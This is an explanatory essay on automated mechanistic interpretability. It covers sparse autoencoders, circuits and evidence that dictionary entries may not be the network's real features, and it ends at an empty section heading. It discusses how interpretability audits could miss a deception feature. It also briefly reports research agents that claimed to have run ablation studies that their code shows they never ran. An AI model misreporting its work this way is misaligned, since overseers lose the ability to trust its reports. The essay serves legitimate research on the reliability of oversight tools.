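# Automated Interpretability and the Risk of a Flawed Decomposition into Features and Circuits

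## Features, circuits and what automation could multiply

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations. Engineers design how a network learns but do not choose what it learns, and training produces billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do. Researchers in the field try to supply that explanation by dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. Since about 2023, they have handed a growing share of this work to AI systems, mostly large language models.

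Interpretability researchers choose how to divide a neural network into units before they describe those units, so their explanations depend on that choice. The chosen units, together with the relations researchers assume between them, are here called an ontology. An anatomist who treated the left half of the chest as an organ could describe it accurately and in detail but would still misunderstand the circulation of the blood. Researchers do not yet know how much of their own ontology is flawed in this way, and language models can now write millions of descriptions based on it.

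### Activations, neurons and superposition

Today's language models are transformers. They read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice. First, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. Then a feed-forward block, the MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers the model computes at one layer for a given input are its activation there, and researchers usually treat them as a vector, h, with n entries. A neuron is one hidden unit inside the MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (such as one that sets negative values to zero), and outputs one number.

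Neurons look like natural units, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem to a human to have nothing in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The survey contrasts them with a hypothetical neuron that outputs a large number at the word "blue" and almost nothing elsewhere. If turning that neuron up by hand also pushed the model's text towards blue things, it would be fair to call it the blue neuron.

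Researchers therefore looked for features, the units of meaning that the network itself is supposed to use, whether or not they line up with neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, that predicts when a concept is present and causally affects behaviour tied to that concept. They caution that a direction that turns a model's refusals up or down may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, or capture everything about how it does so.

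The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for why neurons look polysemantic. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron contributes to many features at once. A flat plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can also fit three directions at 120 degrees to one another, but each one, when active, registers at minus half strength along the other two. This interference does little harm if the three are rarely active together. A space of several thousand dimensions can hold a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so it can fit far more features with little interference between any two.

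This is still a hypothesis, and researchers were disputing it again in autumn 2026. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is real, the right list of directions should let a researcher undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that learns such a list from examples. It reads an activation h and computes m coefficients, most of them zero:

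z = σ(Wh + b)

It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of m learned directions v₁, v₂ and so on:

h ≈ ĥ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

The list of directions is the dictionary. Each direction with its pattern of coefficients is a dictionary entry, which papers often call a latent. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, commonly 2 to 16 times as many. The residual error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce.

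Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the following loss small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and λ sets how heavily they count. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be the more direct way to demand sparsity, but a count moves in jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so training by gradient descent gets nothing to follow. Designers also usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve all the coefficients, double all the directions and lower the loss without making anything sparser. (A popular variant, the top-k SAE, drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest coefficients.)

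Neither term measures meaning or what the network later does with h. A dictionary can therefore do well on both while its entries match nothing that the network uses. Barez and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability, that is, whether training would find the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if the activations really did come from one. In theory, it would if the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap heavily, several different sparse sums can produce the same vector, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among possible others. Experimenters who built known units into a test model have also found dictionaries that miss some of them.

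### Circuits

A circuit is a set of units and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. If the network's computation is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a part of that graph. The standard example is induction. A model that has read "A B C" and later reads "A B" again tends to predict C, partly because an attention head attends from the second B to the earlier C and raises C's score. To test such an account, researchers ablate a unit, which means switching it off or replacing its value, and check whether the behaviour changes.

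The nodes of a circuit can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or individual dictionary entries. For circuits built from dictionary entries, researchers often use a transcoder, a sparse model that imitates what an MLP layer computes, whereas an SAE only reproduces its own input. Substituting transcoders for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace influence from one entry to another. Any mistake in the dictionary carries over into such a circuit, and the edges add further assumptions.

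### The steps that AI systems now carry out

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. They write that when validation fails, researchers must improve either the description or the decomposition. Automated systems tend to leave out the option of improving the decomposition.

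Dictionary training has always been automatic, with gradient descent learning the units after the researcher sets the size and sparsity. Labelling was automated next, using language models. In the classical pipeline, which Barez and colleagues trace to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023, one model reads texts that strongly activate an entry and writes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model uses only that description to predict where the entry will be active in new text. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A low score triggers another attempt at the description, but does not lead to retraining the dictionary.

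Researchers then automated part of circuit tracing. An algorithm called ACDC finds the part of a model's computational graph that matters for a task, but a person still has to define the task, and Sharkey and colleagues note that ACDC and similar algorithms do not describe the parts they find. Newer systems automate more of the work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two coupled loops. In one, an agent proposes rival explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. In the other, an agent searches the space of activations for candidate features.

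Auditing is the most ambitious of these jobs. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda, Barez imagines a doctor who doubts a system's diagnosis and asks the system to explain it. An interpretability agent, a language model that runs its own experiments on another model's internals, would find the features or circuits behind the mistake, choose among several ways of editing the model, make the edit and check for side effects. The edit would be permanent, which would make a wrong unit considerably more harmful, since the doctor could notice that an explanation was medically odd but would have no way to tell that "the lung-infection feature" was never a unit of the model.

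### The worry as an argument

1. Every label and every circuit presupposes an ontology. To claim that entry 4,567 is the model's feature for flattery is to claim that the entry is a unit of the network, and also that the label fits it.
2. Present ontologies are partly wrong, and nobody can say which parts.
3. Automated labelling, tracing and grading mostly take the units as given, and an entry that the network does not use can still earn a high score.
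4. Automation increases the number of claims faster than it increases the supply of checks that do not rely on the same units.

If all four hold, false explanations will accumulate faster than anyone removes them.

Sharkey and colleagues strongly support the second premise. They come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and various universities, and several of them helped build the methods in question. They report broad agreement that the correct way to divide a network into basic units remains a central unsolved problem. They describe satisfying formal definitions of a feature as "elusive", and they are unsure whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful.

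Some of their criticisms challenge the ontology more than others. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This large loss shows only that the dictionary is incomplete; the entries it has might all be sound. The dictionary's dependence on its training data is a more serious problem. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. If a dictionary listed the basic parts of the network, training it on different text should not change the entries so much. Sharkey and colleagues also question whether sparser decompositions are more interpretable, and they point out that an SAE decomposes activations but not the mechanisms that produce them. They urge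 the field to try very different methods, such as decomposing the network's parameters.

They write that "fully automating current pipelines would not yield satisfactory explanations of model behavior". This falls short of the full worry, since unsatisfactory explanations may be obviously unsatisfactory and do no harm. Barez and colleagues come closer when they list "error propagation" among the governance risks of automated interpretability, but they mean faults in the explaining model, which can repeat its systematic mistakes across every feature it analyses. The argument above places the fault earlier, in the units being explained, so even a flawless explaining model would not avoid it.

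Barez and colleagues describe an example that illustrates the third premise. An entry that seems to stand for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A labelling model given the first entry's strongest examples, all of them S-words, would label it "starts with S". That label would score well because it would predict most of the entry's activity, but anyone who took the entry's inactivity to mean that no word starts with S would be wrong about text containing "short".

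### Three ways for errors to grow

People who voice this worry often treat three effects as one, though they call for different remedies. To separate them, suppose that 80% of the entries in a dictionary are real units of the network, and that a language model labels 90% of the real ones correctly. A claim of the form "the network has a feature for X" is then true with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

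**More false claims at the same error rate.** If 280 of every 1,000 labels are false, a million labels include 280,000 false ones. A user who looks up one label at random is no worse off, but the labels become harder to check. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random fraction of automated explanations, such as 5%, which would mean 50,000 reviews for a million labels. The reviewers would also miss most of the false claims. Of every 280, 80 are bad labels on real units, which an expert who reads the same texts as the labelling model might well catch. The other 200 concern unreal units, whose labels may fit their texts perfectly. A better labeller would not fix those 200 either, so raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% only reduces false claims from 280 per thousand to 208.

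Errors compound in a circuit explanation because it combines several claims. For example, it might claim that one feature activates another, which suppresses a third. If an explanation needs five such claims and their errors are independent, all five hold with probability 0.72⁵, or about 0.19. With ten claims, the probability is under 0.04. Independence is a questionable assumption, though, because one dictionary may supply all the units. If that makes the five units all real or all unreal, the chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47. But one time in five, every unit in the chain would be unreal, and the chain might still look coherent.

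Errors can also compound over time. Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models that later serve as interpreters, so an early error becomes a starting assumption.

**Loss of independent checks.** Science copes with unreliable measurements by repeating them, and agents make repetition cheap. But suppose that each analysis is off by b + ε, where b is a bias that all the analyses share and ε is noise that differs from one to the next, with average zero and standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of k analyses is

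b² + s²/k

Repetition shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose a feature really accounts for 50% of some behaviour, the common dictionary raises every estimate by 20 points, and individual agents scatter around that inflated value by 30 points. A single agent is typically off by 36 points. The average of a hundred agents is off by about 20, and so is the average of ten thousand, although the apparent precision keeps improving. The hundred agents would report about 70%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the true value would lie nearly seven standard errors away.

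This third effect seems the most serious, because it prevents the usual remedy for the other two from working. It also has the simplest fix, which is to vary the units. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Two agents would quickly run into that disagreement if they used different dictionaries, but not if they shared one.

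### The case that automation will expose the bad units

An optimist can accept this arithmetic but argue that inexpensive experiments can improve the inputs, 0.8 and 0.9. If automated testing raised both to 0.95, a single claim would hold with probability 0.90 and a chain of five with probability 0.60, three times the earlier figure. A million labels would still include 97,500 false ones, but people act on only a few labels and can test those more thoroughly.

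Interpretability also suits automation unusually well. Chenhao Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents, since most experiments need only a model and some computing power. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability research is likely to yield progress that matters for safety, based on the possibility of verifying that progress automatically. It also concedes that naive automation may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. In *You and Your Research Agent*, staff at the interpretability company Goodfire write that they expect "scaling laws" to emerge soon, which would let developers predict how much computing power they need to make models more interpretable. They expect AI agents to play a major part in reaching that point.

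Large studies can also reveal a bad ontology that small ones cannot. In the invented example, researchers know from test models with built-in features that their labeller errs 10% of the time. When they test its labels on a real network by intervening on the units, 28% of the predictions fail. In ten tests, that is about three failures instead of the expected one, which could be bad luck, but in a thousand it is 280 instead of 100. The labeller's error rate cannot explain the excess, so the researchers have reason to suspect the units. This method requires interventions that fail when a unit isn't real. Some don't, because a direction can change a model's behaviour without being one of the model's own units.

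A small real example of this reasoning comes from *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, which describes an agent that forms hypotheses about SAE features, runs causal experiments and refines its explanations. The agent scored 82%, against 84% for Delphi, an existing automated labelling pipeline without those abilities. Human interpretability researchers, who wrote explanations with the help of prompt tests and steering experiments, scored 58%. Since neither experiments nor expertise improved the labels, the features themselves may limit how good the labels can be, and the paper offers the result as weak evidence for this. The evidence is weak because the score might also favour the style of explanation that language models write, which would help explain the humans' lower result. Still, automation here gave a reason to suspect the dictionary, as the optimists predict.

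Another reply to the worry is that units need not be real to be useful. Sharkey and colleagues themselves allow that confused concepts can have practical value. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure success on a task. If steering along some direction makes a model less sycophantic, the steering works whether or not that direction is a real unit. This reply covers claims that somebody can test on the task itself, but not claims that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer, while a feature with a harmless-sounding description causes the harm.

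The two sides disagree mainly about the fourth premise, which concerns whether automation can produce checks independent of the dictionary as easily as it produces claims that depend on it. The summary of Tan's talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, is less optimistic on this point than the phrase "dream problem" suggests. It says that automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too, and that the tools for evaluating the evaluators do not yet exist. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, but their code showed they had not. Tan's own framework, MechEvalAgent, grades research on whether it followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun and whether its findings extend to new cases. An analysis built on units that are not real could easily pass the first two tests. It might fail the third if the new cases are ones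 where the dictionary does not match the network.

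## Sparse dictionaries tested against known features and random baselines

Researchers can test a dictionary without evaluating its labels. They can train one on artificial activations built from known features and check whether it recovers those features, or they can replace part of a real dictionary with random numbers and check whether its scores fall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and both results weaken the usual evidence that dictionary entries are real units.

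### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the activations. Each SAE had 3,200 dictionary entries, with about 20 active at a time, matching the true values, which engineers normally have to guess.

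The four kinds differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps the 20 largest coefficients for every activation. BatchTopK applies that limit to the average over a batch, so one activation can use 30 entries and another 10. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets coefficients below it to zero. Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation on its own.

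The usual measure of success is explained variance, which compares the average squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. With planted features, the experimenter can also measure recovery. For each true feature f, this is the largest cosine between f and any direction in the dictionary:

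recovery(f) = maxⱼ cos(f, vⱼ)

A cosine of 1 means that some entry points exactly along the feature, and 0 means that the closest entry is perpendicular to it.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four architectures reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%. A second version of the test used more realistic frequencies, from about one activation in 16 for the most common features to one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four architectures then explained about 0.71 of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The bias towards common features arises because the loss is averaged over activations, and the most common feature appears in about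 20,000 times as many activations as the rarest.

A dictionary can explain two thirds of the variance without containing the true features, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap so heavily that many sums of the wrong directions come close to the data. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the true features. In the realistic version, nobody could have told from the explained variance which dictionary had found five times as many features as the rest.

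It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues left out correlations between features and argue that adding them would only make the task harder, which seems plausible. But the artificial task is also unusually hard because its planted features interfere with one another much more. Two random directions in its 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, against 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the real model they later tested. They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, an artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active entries, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. On this test, however, explained variance ranked all four correctly, so it can sometimes be a useful guide.

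Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a different failure with the plain SAE described earlier, which penalises the sum of the coefficients. The test had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average. In 200 training runs reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features, and even under the best settings only 3.6% of features had a matching entry at a cosine of 0.95. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 runs with a more standard training procedure produced no full recovery either. An engineer would have had a warning of this failure, because the share of dictionary entries active at once was 10 to 28 times too large. The failing dictionaries in the test by Korznikov and colleagues had the correct sparsity, so they lacked this warning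 sign.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores instead, by computing them for dictionaries that had been prevented from fitting properly during training. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated the tests on layer 19 and on Meta's Llama-3-8B. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 entries.

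An SAE has an encoder (W and b in the earlier formula), which determines when each entry is active, and a decoder, which is the list of directions. Each baseline restricts one of them:

- Frozen decoder: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the weights W stay random, so chance fixes what each entry responds to. The activation thresholds and the directions still learn.
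- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.

Korznikov and colleagues then applied three common tests of whether entries are meaningful. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini writes and grades the labels, as in the classical pipeline, and the score is the share of 100 test texts it classifies correctly. The probing test gives a classifier only the entry that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. In the editing test, the experimenter transfers coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The editing score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else.

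The best baseline on each test came close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, and they do not all come from the same baseline:

| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
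| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches a trained SAE on every measure. Across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Because each variant had only three training runs, the other comparisons do not show that the baselines perform as well as trained SAEs.

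The soft-frozen decoder, which supplies the interpretability and editing results, is also less random than its name suggests. Each entry must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. An entry that starts out perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about 30 times the overlap expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying fully within reach of any entry, but partial alignment might be enough for a successful edit. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31, editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Either these scores barely depend on the directions or a small learned component is enough to produce them.

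The interpretability result needs a similar qualification. A label describes when an entry is active, which depends on the encoder. In the soft-frozen SAE the encoder trains freely, so entries may well respond to real patterns in the text even if their directions have little significance. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7. A high score is therefore some evidence that an entry picks out a pattern, but very little evidence about the direction used to steer a model with that entry.

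The editing comparison is informative only at layer 12. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve everything but fail to make the intended change. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every variant, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing.

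Even allowing for these objections, the scores can be high, or nearly as high as a trained SAE's, when the dictionary entries are not features of the network. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The scores cannot establish that a trained dictionary has found the network's features or, when a baseline nearly matches it, that it has learned nothing. Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on Gemma, which Korznikov and colleagues take to suggest that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial setting. But if the scores cannot detect whether features were recovered, they cannot show that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

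*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also gives defenders of SAEs some support, though it was not written as a reply to the frozen baselines. Chanin scored one dictionary repeatedly and found that single-entry probing results must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, which is more than the 0.03 gap above. Two other measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, got worse as SAEs trained. The most reliable measure was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Imprecise tests would produce near-ties even if trained dictionaries were much better, so better tests might still separate them from the baselines.

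Labels written and graded by language models had made dictionaries look sound. The same automatic grading then helped expose the problem, because it allowed the control experiment to be run with little compute, about 12 hours on one GPU for each dictionary. A person still had to think of running the control. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines beside it and report the gap on each measure.

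### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have identified several ways in which dictionary entries differ from the expected features. These distortions are easier to understand than the overall scores, and some follow directly from the loss.

Splitting occurs when a dictionary grows. A small dictionary may have one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger one may instead have separate entries for digits in base64, letters in base64 and encoded ASCII text, with no general entry. Even if a language model labelled all three correctly, a reader of the labels could wrongly conclude that the network has no general concept of base64.

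Absorption leaves the general entry in place, but the entry fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, as when the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on "short". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions D and L, each of length 1, and activates both at strength 1 for a labrador. A faithful dictionary needs two coefficients of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with an entry along D + L can rebuild the same activation with one coefficient of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The "dog" entry then stays inactive on labradors, and the total loss is lower even though the reconstruction is equally accurate.

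Hedging happens when an SAE's dictionary is too small to hold two correlated features separately, so the SAE mixes part of one into the entry for the other (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, *Feature Hedging*, 2025). Suppose half of all dogs in the text are labradors, and the dictionary has room for one dog entry. If the entry points exactly along the dog direction, D, it misses all of the labrador direction, L, on every labrador. Tilting it towards L adds a small error on other dogs but removes a larger one on labradors. The total squared error is smallest at a tilt of about 32 degrees, where it is 62% lower than with no tilt. At that tilt, the entry has a cosine of 0.85 with D, so a test with a threshold of 0.8 would count "dog" as recovered, although steering with the entry would also push the model towards labradors.

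Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives most of this from the training objective, without assuming anything about how the network produced its activations. He works out what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can lower its loss. For two entries A and B, he subtracts the mean from B's coefficients and rescales them so that "off" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the two entries' directions must then lie within the range of values that B takes on inputs where A is off.

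Two unrelated, rarely active features pass easily. While A is off, B is sometimes off and sometimes strongly on, so the range covers everything from −1 to 1 and any angle between their entries is allowed. But if A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B is off whenever A is off, so the range is the single point −1. The cosine must then be exactly 1, which would make the two entries identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general feature and a more specific one that is active only alongside it, even if the network uses both. Splitting and absorption each avoid this by making the entries mutually exclusive, and absorption does so by in effect splitting "dog" into "labrador" and "other dogs".

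A related condition concerns entries missing from the dictionary. If it has a "dog" entry but no "labrador" entry, the optimal "dog" entry includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is much the same as hedging. Dorrell also explains why some dictionaries contain pairs of entries that point in opposite directions. When a quantity is active more than half the time, the loss is lower if it is split into two opposite halves than if it has one entry. A labelling model would probably give the halves separate names.

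These results describe the best possible dictionary under the plain loss, and real training may not reach it. Plascencia's runs did not reach it, because theory predicts that nested features should merge and no pair met the criterion for a merge. Real SAEs may come closer. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of entries from an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violations on the kind of web text used in training, but did find them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One entry that encoded islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code. A labelling model that had seen only the web text would have given this entry a label that was accurate there but useless to a programmer. Dorrell suggests using such violations as an easily computed warning that a dictionary no longer fits the data, and an automated system could run that check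 before it used any labels.

### Seeds, sizes and curves

Dictionaries trained from different random starting points can disagree when several ways of dividing the same material reduce the loss about equally. If a dictionary has room for two entries about dogs, one run might settle on "labradors" and "other dogs", and another on "dogs at home" and "dogs outdoors". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seeds. For dictionaries with 131,000 entries on Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of the entries had a counterpart in the other run.

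Differences between dictionaries matter if some work better than others in practice, and Kendiukhov (2026) reports such a case in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a map that marks where a survey's software detected an object. Shifting that map by 25 pixels cut the estimated brightness by 79%, although the image had not changed. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by adding to the model's activations a direction built from dictionary entries.

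Fifteen dictionaries restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness. Three that differed only in their seed restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, so an agent that trained a single dictionary would report a result that depended mostly on the seed. All fifteen beat a random direction, which restored 13.4%, so their entries carried some information. But thirteen restored less than a much simpler method, which restored 64.3%. That method subtracts the average activation under a shifted map from the average under a correct one. Reconstruction quality did not identify the best dictionaries. The one that rebuilt activations best restored 53.5%, and the one that restored the most was worse than average at rebuilding them.

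Dictionary size also matters, and engineers choose it largely by budget. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only add entries that smaller ones lack. They moved entries from a large dictionary into a small one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been incomplete. Others duplicated what it already had and could only replace existing entries. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that entries often split into simpler ones. "Einstein", for example, split into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The large dictionary therefore contained units that were not basic, and neither size gave a canonical list of the network's units.

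All of this still assumes that features are separate directions. Some may be curves or surfaces instead. The day of the year, for instance, could lie on a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January. An SAE has no way to represent a circle as one unit, but it can cover it with many entries, each active over a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that this can use up a dictionary. ("Manifold" is the general term for such curves and surfaces.)

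Training can be modelled as allocating dictionary entries among features. If the error on a common curve keeps shrinking as more entries cover it, then finer coverage can lower the loss more than a first entry for a rare feature would. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on a curve covered by n entries falls as n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the curve takes a growing share of the dictionary. In one simulation with a single such curve, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. A labelling system would not reveal this problem, because it could name each arc accurately ("early March", "mid-March") and produce millions of good labels without ever describing the circle that the arcs form.

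Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their position around it, the SAEs soon stopped adding arcs. If real features have that shape, each curve may take up only a few dictionary entries.

### The case that dictionaries converge on real features

Most defenders of SAEs accept these distortions and regard them as faults of particular designs. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, are meant to preserve general entries alongside specific ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that this design recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common. Present tests make it difficult to tell whether such redesigns are progress. Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds, and on many measures a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher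 or agent that searched for better architectures by maximising those scores would mostly be selecting noise.

Identifiability theorems offer a more principled defence. Dorrell mentions recent proofs that SAEs recover the true features if these are extremely rare and their directions do not overlap positively, and Plascencia says that the failed runs do not show that recovery is impossible. But the proofs apply only if real activations meet their conditions, which is difficult to show when nobody knows the true features.

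In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to get around this by deriving consequences that can be checked without knowing the features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list of M. They also assume that no small group of atoms nearly cancels out and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. From these assumptions they prove that the list is unique in a strong sense, namely that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K entries at once for some activation.

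Real dictionaries have fewer entries than there are atoms, and training only approximates the optimum, so the second theorem matters more. It guarantees that a dictionary with m entries will contain every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, provided the sparsity is right and training gets reasonably close to the optimum. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, or something like a thousand for a million entries. Simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

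Peng and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The overlap was mostly zero and never above 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Frozen decoders would fail these tests because two sets of random directions in thousands of dimensions have essentially no matches. Matches between trained dictionaries are therefore better evidence than any of the scores that the frozen baselines nearly equaled.

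Peng and colleagues also found general entries that returned after splitting. In the 512-entry dictionary for Google's embedding model, an entry for the prefix "a" covered 96% of the "ab" cases. In the 2,048-entry dictionary, the "a" entry covered only 24%, since "ab" now had its own entry. In the 131,072-entry dictionary, it covered 95%, even though "ab" still had a separate entry. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries at once as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from demanding too much sparsity.

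This seems to contradict Dorrell, who shows that a general feature and its special case cannot coexist at the optimum, and that a dictionary with unlimited entries can end up with one for every data point. Dorrell's loss penalizes the sum of the coefficients, so merging "dog" and "labrador" always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active entries and apply no penalty below the cap, so merging gains nothing unless the cap binds. They also exclude dictionaries with nearly parallel entries, which rules out one entry per data point. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that engineers should replace the sum penalty with a well-chosen cap. Choosing the cap well is hard because nobody knows K for a real model.

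Even in the theory, hierarchy leaves an ambiguity. If a labrador is always a dog, the same activation can be written in two ways for any positive λ (here just a number):

pD + cL = (p + λc)D + c(L − λD)

Here p and c are the strengths of "dog" and "labrador". Both versions activate the same two entries on the same texts, so they would get the same labels, but their "labrador" directions differ. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees recovery of when each feature is active, but not of its direction. This means the labels might be reliable even when steering with the learned directions is not.

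Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the residual streams of language models, where most interpretability work takes place, though they call this the natural next step. Persistence also does not show that a network uses a direction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* gives a small example from a network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The standard procedure found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds. When the researchers altered the matching entries, only one family affected the forecast more than random entries did. That family describes how far an option's strike price lies from the market price.

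## Circuits traced through a replacement model

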